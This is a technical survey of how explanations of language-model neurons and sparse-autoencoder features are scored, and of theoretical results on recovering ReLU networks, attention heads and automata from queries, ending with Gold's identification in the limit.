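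Sampling from several sources limits how often an explanation can be wrong on any one of them. If a researcher draws equally from ten collections and her explanation is wrong on at most 1 percent of the mixture, it is wrong on at most 10 percent of any one collection. This doesn't protect against an adversary, who can pick inputs where the explanation is wrong.

She can also use *importance sampling*, drawing the more informative inputs more often and giving each a smaller weight in the average, so the result still describes the original distribution. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used it to choose which images to show human raters, and cut the cost about thirtyfold compared with uniform sampling. Importance sampling would also reduce the 3 million inputs for the rare exception to about 3,000 if she could sample from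 a group of inputs in which the exception is a thousand times as common. To find that group, she would need some idea of what triggers the exception.

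## How neuron and feature explanations are tested in practice

The language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add millions of features. Nobody can label that many components by hand, so one language model usually writes the descriptions and another tests them. Researchers still choose the texts given to both models, and that choice determines which rival descriptions a test can rule out.

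An explanation such as "words about colour" yields predictions only when someone uses it to guess what the component will do. Any score therefore measures the explanation and its reader together, and either can cause a low score.

### Top-activating texts and simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for this work. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps for each neuron:

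1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and have it write a short description.
3. Have GPT-4 read only the description and predict the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word) of some test texts. Researchers call this *simulation*.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

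Most neurons are rarely active, so random test texts alone would reveal little. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI scored each neuron's description on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

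Ten such texts can exclude a description that is unrelated to the strongest activations, or one so broad that it covers ordinary prose. They do not rule out most of the competing descriptions between these extremes. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random texts will include one only about 0.5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the description can score perfectly even though the neuron does not respond to "2001".

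### Plausible descriptions that failed

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of four text collections, which held 624,712 sentences in all. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

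The control experiment is more damaging. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody expects to represent anything), and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. In the final layer, where the researchers ran this experiment, a clear pattern among a neuron's ten top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron detects it.

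Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron descriptions that scored highest in the 2023 pipeline, at 0.8 or above. They measured *precision*, the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each in a sentence. They measured *recall*, the share of activating texts that fit the description, by searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asking GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the description.

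Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The neuron for "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for colour words responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

Descriptions with higher simulation scores did no better on the new texts. The correlation was −0.1, though all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would make a relationship hard to detect. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as active, and a description based on the strongest activations may well miss weak ones. Even so, an error rate of about a third on texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit the description is high for the best half-percent of neurons.

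### Detection and fuzzing

Many newer methods replace simulation with yes/no questions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 activating examples of 32 tokens and asked for a description. They then tested the description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. In *detection*, the scoring model judges whether the feature is active anywhere in an example. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens match the description.

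Scoring 100,000 features by detection cost about $590, compared with at least $3,600 by simulation with the same model. The savings let Paulo and colleagues take ten activating examples from each tenth of each feature's activation range, which excludes descriptions that fit only the strongest activations. Descriptions based on top examples alone did noticeably worse on weakly activating texts. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more, but some were too broad.

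The non-activating examples rule out much less. EleutherAI, the group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" appears after some other word in one random text in 500. A sample of 100 random texts then has an 18 percent chance of including at least one such text. If it does, a scorer using the overly broad description "stop" will usually get only one of 200 answers wrong because of it. The overly narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'" fails on every activating text with "won't". If a third of the 100 activating texts contain "won't", the scorer gets about 33 answers wrong.

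| Test texts | Rival: "stop" | Rival: "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | Survives | Fails only if some contain "won't stop" |
| Activating texts from the whole range | Survives | Fails |
| Random texts | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Texts that a model writes to fit the description | Fails | Survives |
| Texts with "stop" after any other word | Fails | Survives |

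*Semantic Regexes* (2025) also concludes that detection and fuzzing scores tolerate descriptions that are slightly too broad, while scores based on generated texts tolerate descriptions that are slightly too narrow. Activating texts alone cannot rule out a description whose only fault is being too broad, however many are tested. Learning theorists study this problem as learning from positive examples only.

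### Sanity checks on the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used these two errors to test the scoring formulas. They started with a concept that matches a neuron and a list of the inputs where the concept is present. In the *missing labels test*, they removed half of those labels at random to imitate an overly narrow description. In the *extra labels test*, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate an overly broad one. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of neurons in both tests.

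Only five of 18 formulas clearly passed. One that failed was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on the rest. A detection test with equal numbers of both kinds of input estimates this quantity. Suppose the concept is present in one input in a thousand and matches the neuron exactly. Doubling the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept adds one wrong label per thousand inputs. Balanced accuracy then falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67.

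Correlation, the formula that Bills and colleagues used, passed when the inputs were a uniform sample. When half the inputs came from the top activations, its score fell in the extra labels test for only 60 percent of real neurons. On neurons whose function the researchers already knew, correlation ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones better than any other formula, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but it scored only 0.66 with top-and-random inputs. This mixture of inputs made simulation affordable but removed much of correlation's ability to detect overly broad descriptions.

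Human raters have the same problem if they see only top-activating inputs. According to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues in *Beyond Top Activations*, most crowdsourced studies show raters only these inputs. Their alternative uses 180 inputs per neuron and three raters, and costs about $2.20 per description. They expected it to estimate the correlation to within roughly 20 to 25 percent.

Passing the two sanity checks is necessary but not sufficient, because a score can also depend on how the test items were built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied the fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. The software marks only strongly activating tokens in activating examples. In non-activating examples, it marks as many tokens as the average number on which the feature is active at all. Activating examples therefore have 1.9 marks on average, and non-activating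 examples have 3.6.

On 1,001 runs, a rule that was given the second number and answered "yes" to any example with a different number of marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. In a preregistered test on 500 further features, a rule that used only a run's marks, with no advance information, reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

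Chen found no sign that the language models used this shortcut, and the one he checked scored about the same with the shortcut removed. The published descriptions may therefore be as good as people thought, but a high fuzzing score is weak evidence of that. Chen proposes that a scorer should beat every rule that ignores the description, and should fail when given a different feature's description. One commercial model met much of this standard on ordinary stretches of text from 49 features. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right description and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

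Scores can also vary when the component hasn't changed. van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under different random draws from one text collection. For simulation and detection, the lists overlapped about as much as expected by chance. When they changed only the wording of the descriptions, consistent differences between features accounted for about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores. Detection and simulation scores were much more stable under rewording.

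In a modern counterpart to the BERT control, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that partly random dictionaries of features score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several automated measures. To claim that a feature is real, a researcher needs this kind of comparison as well as a good score.

Yes/no scoring also ignores how strongly a component responds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on 80 artificial features, each with a known rule for three levels of activation. A method passed on a feature if it scored the correct description above a reversed one. The detection-style and fuzzing-style methods passed on at most 22 features, while a method designed to use activation strength passed on all 80.

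### Near misses

A *hard negative* is a text that resembles the activating texts but does not activate the component. Hard negatives often distinguish the right description from one that is too broad, but they are difficult to find without already knowing what the component does.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". The experts' notes on these 101 features mention algebra, scientific writing and particular grammatical positions, so the label is evidently too coarse for some of them.

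McCann proposes finding the eight features most similar to the one under study and, for each pair, collecting texts on which only one of the two is active. A good description should let a scorer tell which texts belong to which feature. This would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection score, and McCann has not yet run it on machine-written descriptions. Some of the 101 features may also be copies of one function in different layers. If their activations match on every input, "plural nouns" could correctly describe each of them, and no text could be used to tell them apart.

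*SAEExplainer* tested feature descriptions with human annotators and hard negatives. Three annotators each read a description and two similar texts, then tried to pick the one that activated the feature. With the method's own descriptions, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Because the texts were similar, a description that named only the general topic would have helped little.

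In the blog post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, one pipeline described a feature as responding to guides for selling products online, while another tied it to the word "Redbubble" and to instructions for that shopping site. A selling guide for eBay would be a good first test, because only the first description predicts that the feature will respond to it. Neither the post's labelling methods nor its scoring tests had settled such cases, since all the scores were close to chance.

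### Agents that choose their own inputs

An agent can also look for distinguishing inputs while it tests an explanation. In a simple version from 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to a neuron's description, then revise the description after seeing the neuron's activations. This raised the scores.

Researchers need components whose function they know to measure what an agent gains by choosing inputs. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 of them for *FIND*. Some return a high value for words related to a hidden topic, such as road transport. Others apply a factual relation, such as country to capital, and some of these return "undefined" for one region. The researchers compared an agent that chose every input, a model that saw only fixed examples, and an agent that saw those examples before running its own experiments. They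 scored each description of a function by whether another model could use it to pick the matching case out of three, so a useless description would succeed about 33 percent of the time.

| Model | Kind of function | Agent chooses every input | Fixed examples only | Fixed examples, then agent's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hidden topic | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Factual relation | 78% | 74% | 92% |
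| GPT-3.5 | Hidden topic | 39% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | Factual relation | 37% | 64% | 68% |

For the hidden topics, agents did much worse when they chose inputs from scratch than when they read examples. They tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't activate a function that responds only to arachnids. As with the earlier example of a component that is on for one input in a million, each "off" answer rules out very little. The fixed examples solved this problem because people had picked two of the ten inputs to match the function. Once an agent has an input that activates the component, it can use its own queries to find the limits of the description, which is probably why combining examples with queries worked best on factual relations.

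These results come from models now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The scoring was also lenient about exceptions. When a relation had an exceptional region, only two of the ten test questions came from it, so a description that omitted the exception could still get the other eight right. Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately.

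*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the combined approach to real features, with GPT-5 as the agent. The agent reads the ten top-activating texts, proposes four rival descriptions, and writes a test text for each. After seeing the activations, it accepts, rejects or refines each description, then repeats the process. One feature's catalogue description, "English negative contractions using 'n't'", fit the top-activating texts. The agent tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

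The researchers compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, *generative accuracy*, which measures how reliably new texts based on the description activate the feature, rose from 0.30 to 0.59. *Predictive accuracy* on held-out texts rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Some of the gain in generative accuracy would be expected from narrower descriptions even if they were no more correct, because texts written from a narrow description nearly always activate the feature. The gain in predictive accuracy is better evidence that choosing inputs improved the descriptions, but it was zero in one of the twelve layers.

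The imbalance arises because the agent's main test is to write a text that should activate the feature if the description is right. If the text fails to activate it, the description is too broad, but this test cannot show that a description is too narrow. To find a trigger that the description leaves out, the agent has to try texts that should *not* activate the feature according to the description, or start from more varied examples.

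A newer agent, described in *From Input to Output* (2026), revises its explanation of what activates a feature together with its explanation of how the feature affects the model's output. Even with better tools, agents can still draw the wrong conclusions. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gave agents 20 concepts and had them design contrasting texts to find the matching features in a language model. The agents often misread their own measurements and had trouble separating a concept from the format in which it appeared. For example, comparing a French recipe with an English news report does not isolate a feature for French, because the texts differ in format as well as language.

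### Translating activations into text

Some recent tools describe a model's activations directly in words, without using a list of features. In December 2025, Anthropic described *Activation Oracles*, language models that it trains to answer questions about their own activations. Each answer concerns the activations on one input, so it does not explain a component by giving a rule for all inputs. Testing these answers raises a similar problem, because a fluent answer may contain details that the activations do not support.

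*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests explanations with 658 pairs of hard negatives and two questions per pair. A language model judge answers each question with the matching explanation, with the explanation from the other half of the pair, and with no explanation. The judge may do much better with the matching explanation than with the wrong one because the matching one is useful or because the wrong one is misleading. The comparison with no explanation separates these two effects.

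## Recovering real-valued network components from queries

Most of the scores above reduce a component's response to active or inactive. The activation is a real number, though, and exact readings of it can identify one component from an infinite class. The earlier lower bound from counting possible answers no longer helps, because a single reading can take infinitely many values.

### Readings and signs

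An *affine* function of d inputs is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant: f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. Reading it with every input at 0 gives b, and raising only input i to 1 then changes the value by wᵢ. So d + 1 exact readings can determine the function everywhere. Fewer readings leave at least one of the d + 1 unknowns undetermined.

That count assumes the weights could be any real numbers. If the researcher knows that b and the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 999, one reading is enough. She sets the inputs to 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on, and each group of three digits in the output is then b or one of the weights. An exact real number can hold any amount of information, so a theorem that assumes exact answers may overstate what can be learned from an actual measurement. If the software rounds activations to 16 bits, for example, each reading supplies at most 16 bits.

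Reading only the sign of a function gives one bit. Suppose f(t) = t − c, with c between 0 and 1. One exact reading at t = 0 gives c, while twenty sign readings, each halving the remaining range, locate c to within a millionth. Sign readings can never distinguish f from 2f, because the two have the same sign everywhere.

### One neuron with two inputs

Many networks use the *ReLU* function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose a neuron computes f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 3), and the researcher knows only that it has the form max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

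1. She keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. The readings at x₁ = 0 and 1 are both 0, so the slope there is 0. The readings at 4 and 5 are 5 and 7, so the slope there is 2. Somewhere in between is a kink.
2. The sloping line, 5 + 2(x₁ − 4), reaches 0 at x₁ = 1.5, so that is where the kink lies.
3. On the active side the slope is w₁, so w₁ = 2. At the kink the weighted sum is 0, so 2 × 1.5 + b = 0 and b = −3.
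4. At x₁ = 4, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the reading from 5 to 4, so w₂ = −1.

Three suitable readings on the active side would be enough to recover one neuron, because the neuron is affine there. Kinks matter when a component adds up several neurons. Crossing one neuron's kink changes the slope by that neuron's contribution alone, which separates it from the others. But the change doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend at the same place by the same amount, and their difference is z. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) avoids trying every combination of active sides by adding one affine term to the reconstructed network, which corrects for all the wrong guesses.

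If a neuron is active on only a fraction p of random inputs, finding an input that activates it takes about 1/p tries. If the neuron is exactly a ReLU and any input is allowed, it is quicker to query far out in both directions along a line through the origin. For almost any such line, a point far enough out in one of the two directions will activate the neuron. This method can fail if some answers are wrong. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) allows arbitrary errors as long as some ReLU neuron fits the answers well on average over inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Inputs far from the origin hardly ever occur in that distribution, so the answers there may be worthless.

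The method's squared error is at most a constant factor times that of the best neuron, plus a tolerance ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it uses about d + min(1/p, 1/ε) queries, which is provably close to the best possible. A researcher restricted to a ready-made pool of random inputs needs about d/p queries. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs (d = 1,000) that is active one time in a thousand (p = 0.001), that is roughly a million queries instead of 2,000.

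### What the function leaves open

Different weights can produce the same function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, list two trivial symmetries of ReLU networks. The function stays the same if two neurons in the same layer swap places, or if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by that number. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 3) equals 1.5 × max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 6). A network's weights are *identifiable* if all other weights that give the same function in the same architecture differ from them only by these symmetries.

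Explanations that differ only in the order or scale of the hidden neurons therefore count as one. Others stay apart, including some that yes/no inputs cannot separate. The two designs for XOR have rough ReLU counterparts:

- max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)
- max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

Both functions give 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four corner inputs. At a = b = 0.5, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0, so one query there distinguishes them.

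Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of identifiable weight settings. In that region, the number of independent ways the function can vary equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one scale that does not affect the function. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

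Other regions of the same weight space may not be identifiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a simple necessary condition for identifiability, which fails when a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative weights and a negative bias. Such a neuron never activates, because the neurons feeding it never output a negative number, so its weights could be any negative numbers. Removing dead neurons isn't always enough. In the same paper, Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which no neuron is dispensable but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) studies symmetries that span at least three layers. In these cases, an explanation of one hidden neuron can be wrong even though the network containing it matches the original on every input.

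### From one hidden layer to many

The difficulty of recovering a ReLU network depends heavily on whether it can hide a narrow bump. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example with three neurons:

F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ)

This function is 0 everywhere except between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls again. The slope is 0 on both sides of this bump, so bisection cannot locate it, and finding it takes on the order of 1/δ queries. The bump is like the exception in the single-exception class, but with infinitely many possible locations. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of queries is enough for exact recovery.

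Chen, Klivans and Meka therefore aim for a small average squared error under Gaussian inputs. They prove this is possible for every network with one hidden layer, however its weights are arranged. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε.

Daniely and Granot recover networks exactly by excluding those that violate a regularity condition with parameter δ. Among other things, the condition requires that, along the lines they search, each straight piece of the network's output has length at least δ and no two pieces lie on the same line. The bump violates the second requirement. For d inputs and n hidden neurons, their method needs on the order of nd + n log(1/δ) queries. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, the first term is 5,000, close to the network's 5,100 weights and biases. The condition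 is mild unless somebody designed the network to violate it, because tiny random changes to the weights make almost any network regular.

Polynomially many queries are also enough to recover a network with two hidden layers, if the first hidden layer has no more neurons than there are inputs and a change in any first-layer neuron always changes the output. Most networks meet the second condition when the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

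The cryptographic obstacle described earlier applies to deeper networks. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient method can learn every network of a certain fixed depth, even approximately and even if it can query any real-valued input. Under one of these assumptions, the result already holds for networks with six hidden layers.

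A second obstacle is the number of queries needed to guarantee accuracy on every input, which more computing power does not reduce. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, consider networks with 15 input variables between 0 and 1, seven layers of up to 45 neurons, and weights no larger than 2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 at every point takes about 10^160 queries, even if each query can depend on earlier answers. The number needed for a small *average* error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

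*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network has q parameters and an analytic activation function, such as tanh, almost any fixed list of 2q + 1 inputs distinguishes every two functions the network could compute. No finite list does this for ReLU networks. But a tanh network can approximate the bump arbitrarily closely, so that its outputs at the other inputs differ from 0 by only a tiny amount. Applying the theorem requires measuring outputs precisely enough to detect that difference, and the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to compute the weights from the outputs.

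*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for recovering a special kind of deep network from queries. Each neuron raises its input to a fixed even power of at least 4, each layer is narrower than the one before, and all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Further conditions keep the neurons distinguishable. The method recovers one layer at a time, using the recovered layers to find inputs that produce a chosen query to the next. For L layers, the number of queries grows as d to a power of about L², whereas treating the network as an arbitrary polynomial gives a power that grows exponentially with L. Networks in use rarely satisfy these conditions, so the result mainly shows that depth alone doesn't make recovery infeasible.

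### Attention heads

Attention is easier to recover than ReLU layers in one respect. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single head whose output is one number. A d × d matrix W determines how much weight the head gives each position, and a vector v of length d determines the value that is weighted. Inputs with one position reveal v, because all the weight falls on that position. With two positions, the weight on the first is a known S-shaped function of an expression linear in W, so inverting that function turns each output into a linear equation. The method uses d² + d queries, one per unknown, provided v is not zero. If W has low rank r, as it does in most language models, on the order of rd queries are enough.

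Inverting the S-shaped function magnifies errors. Attention weights of 0.9999 and 0.99999 differ by less than a ten-thousandth, but the underlying scores are 9.2 and 11.5. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by scaling the inputs to keep the attention weights away from 0 and 1. If the entries of W and v are bounded and the nonzero entries of v are not too small, on the order of d² approximate readings are then enough to approximate the parameters.

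With several heads, the output doesn't always determine what each one does. If two heads have the same W, only the sum of their vectors affects the output, so different accounts of what each head contributes can fit equally well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover everything else, up to the order of the heads, with 4Hd² − 2H + 1 exact queries for H heads. For eight heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries, about four per parameter. Small errors in the answers cause proportional errors in the parameters, by a factor that depends on the model and can be arbitrarily large. In both papers, W is a product of two stored matrices, which queries can't recover separately.

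### Automata from trained networks

Other work extracts a smaller description than the weights. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied Angluin's automata algorithm to trained recurrent networks and obtained accurate finite automata, even from networks with large states. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they divided the possible states into finitely many regions and compared the proposed automaton with the simplified network this produced.

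When the proposal and the simplified version disagree on a sequence, running the network on it shows whether the sequence is a counterexample to the proposal or the simplified version's regions are too coarse. When they agree, both may still differ from the network on some untested sequence. The comparison requires observing the network's state, so it is not a black-box method.

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no state of this kind to divide up. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) extends the approach to transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the earlier method first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the resulting automaton describes the recurrent network. If the two networks differ on an input, the automaton can be wrong about the transformer, and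 checking it against the recurrent network won't reveal the error. The later paper extracts automata directly from the transformer.

Large vocabularies cause a separate problem. Angluin's algorithm needs a destination for every combination of state and symbol, so an automaton with three states and 50,000 word-pieces needs 150,000 destinations. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a method that instead learns from recorded runs and can handle very large or infinite alphabets. But a passive method cannot request the sequence that would separate two candidates. Some components also have no exact finite automaton. For example, if a component tracks brackets nested to any depth, every finite automaton fails at some depth.

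### Parameters as an explanation

A correct list of weights meets the strict requirement for an explanation, and for one neuron it can also be readable. The neuron in the example is active when twice the first input exceeds the second by more than 3. Anyone who knows what the two inputs represent can use that description, but a list of 5,100 numbers can't be read that way.

A recovered network may also differ internally from the original. Chen, Klivans and Meka's method returns a network that only approximates the original and may have quite different neurons. Even Daniely and Granot's exact reconstruction may contain neurons that are active on inputs where the originals are inactive. Claims about individual hidden neurons therefore require identifiable weights as well as a matching function.

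For components of language models, the harder assumption to meet is that the researcher can choose any real-valued input. A neuron in a middle layer receives its inputs from the layers below. Researchers who can set those inputs freely can usually read the neuron's weights too, so they don't need to infer them. If they can only choose texts, they are querying a deep network made up of the neuron and everything below it, and most of the inputs in these proofs can't be produced by any text.

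## Open-ended explanation classes and identification in the limit

A finite automaton that tracks nested brackets to depth ten needs more states than one that stops at depth five, and a researcher may have no reason to stop at either depth. If an explanation can be a computer program of any length, the explanation class is infinite, and query bounds that depend on its size are no longer finite. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker goal for such classes, called identification in the limit, which requires the learner to settle on a correct explanation eventually but sets no limit on how long that takes.

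### Gold's model

In *Learning Recursive Functions*, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe learning in Gold's model as a process that never ends. At each step, the learner receives the target function's value on one more input and names an explanation. Inputs may arrive in any order, but every input must eventually arrive. The learner *identifies a function in the limit* if it changes its explanation only finitely many times and the final one is correct. It identifies a class if it identifies every function in the class.

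Choosing the inputs can speed up identification, but it doesn't make any more classes identifiable, because a learner that eventually receives every input can wait for the ones it would have chosen.

For components that are either on or off, Gold distinguished two kinds of data. A *complete record* eventually contains every input, marked on or off. A *positive record* eventually contains every input that turns the component on, and no others. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) calls these "informant" and "text", but I use different names because "text" already has a meaning in this report.

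### Keeping the first explanation that fits

Suppose a program can list the explanations in the class as e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, and can compute what each one predicts for any input. Given a complete record, the learner can always name the first explanation on the list that fits the record so far. Gold called this *identification by enumeration*, and it always succeeds:

1. Let eₙ be the first correct explanation on the list. Each of the n explanations before it is wrong on at least one input.
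2. All those inputs arrive eventually, so after finitely many steps the record has ruled out all n.
3. The correct explanation fits every record, so the learner never moves past it.

For example, a class might contain the base explanation "French and contains a number" and every variant that differs from it on exactly one text, of any length. The list starts with the base explanation, followed by the variant with an exception at the first possible text, then the one with an exception at the second, and so on. The learner outputs the base explanation until it observes an exception, so it changes its answer at most once.

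Identification by enumeration may need n changes of mind to reach eₙ. Zeugmann and Zilles describe a method by Barzdin and Freivalds that makes far fewer wrong predictions. The method divides the list into blocks of rapidly increasing size and predicts each value by a majority vote within the current block, much as in the halving argument. If the correct explanation is the millionth on the list, it makes fewer than 80 wrong predictions.

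The learner must be able to compute every prediction. If some programs on the list run forever on some inputs, the learner may wait forever for a prediction, and no general method can determine whether the wait will end.

### No signal to stop

If the component in the exception example has no exception, the learner's explanation is right from the first step and never changes, but no finite number of texts can prove it right. After a million texts without an exception, infinitely many explanations with an exception still fit.

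Zeugmann and Zilles call a class *finitely learnable* if a learner can also signal when it has finished. They credit Lindner with proving that no class with an *accumulation point* is finitely learnable. An accumulation point is an explanation e in the class such that every finite record of e also fits some other member. If the learner announces e as its final answer after some finite record, it makes the same announcement when the other member that fits this record is correct, because it has seen the same record. The base explanation is an accumulation point of the exception class, so the exception class is not finitely learnable.

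Identification in the limit does not constrain a learner's guesses over any finite period. A learner that guesses arbitrarily for a billion steps and then switches to enumeration still meets the definition. Showing that a class is identifiable in the limit therefore gives a researcher no reason to trust her current explanation.

### When no learner succeeds

A *total computable function* is one computed by a program that halts on every input. Gold proved that no learner can identify the class of all total computable functions, even from complete records. Enumeration fails because no list of explanations with computable predictions includes every total computable function. For any such list, the function that maps input number x to eₓ(x) + 1 is computable but differs from every function on the list.

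Ruling out every other method takes a longer argument. Here the learner is a program, and the inputs arrive in a fixed order.

1. Start with any finite record and suppose that all later values are 0. That would make the function computable, so the learner must eventually name a program that predicts 0 for the next input.
2. Simulate the learner on longer and longer runs of zeros until it names a program that outputs some value for the next input. Set the true value there to one more than that output.
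3. Repeat from the longer record.

The function built this way is computable because the procedure only simulates a program. But the learner is wrong about the function infinitely often, so it never settles on a correct explanation. The same argument shows that the learner fails even if it may keep switching between equivalent explanations. Zeugmann and Zilles add that more classes become learnable if the final explanation may have finitely many errors, but this class is still not learnable.

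Complete records would provide enough evidence to identify the total computable functions in the limit, so the obstacle is computation. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that every countable class is identifiable from complete records if the learner need not be a program, and the total computable functions are a countable class.

I doubt that this theorem limits explanations of network components. The functions in the proof can take arbitrarily long to compute, whereas a language model performs a known amount of arithmetic on a text of a given length. As Papazov and Flammarion (2025) show in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, a learner can identify all functions computable in polynomial time from inputs and outputs alone. It can pair each program with a time limit and discard the pair if the program overruns. (Rough limits on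 the running time, supplied with each answer, are enough even for functions outside such a class.)

### Positive cases only

Positive records create a difficulty that unlimited computing power doesn't remove. Suppose a feature fires either on every French text or only on some finite collection of French texts that the model has memorised. With a complete record, enumeration identifies the right explanation. Gold proved that with positive records no learner can do so for every member of this class:

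1. Show the learner one French text again and again. It must eventually name the collection containing only that text, or it would fail if that collection were correct.
2. Then repeat a second French text until the learner names the collection of those two, and continue in the same way with a third, a fourth and so on.
3. The resulting record contains every French text and nothing else, so it is a valid positive record for "fires on every French text". But the learner has named a finite collection infinitely often and never settles on that explanation.

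The argument works for any class that contains an infinite set and all its finite subsets, such as the class of sets of texts that finite automata recognise. The problem is easy if the researcher knows in advance whether she is looking at the infinite set or one of its finite subsets. If she knows the set is finite, she can always name the texts seen so far, which will be right once all of them have appeared.

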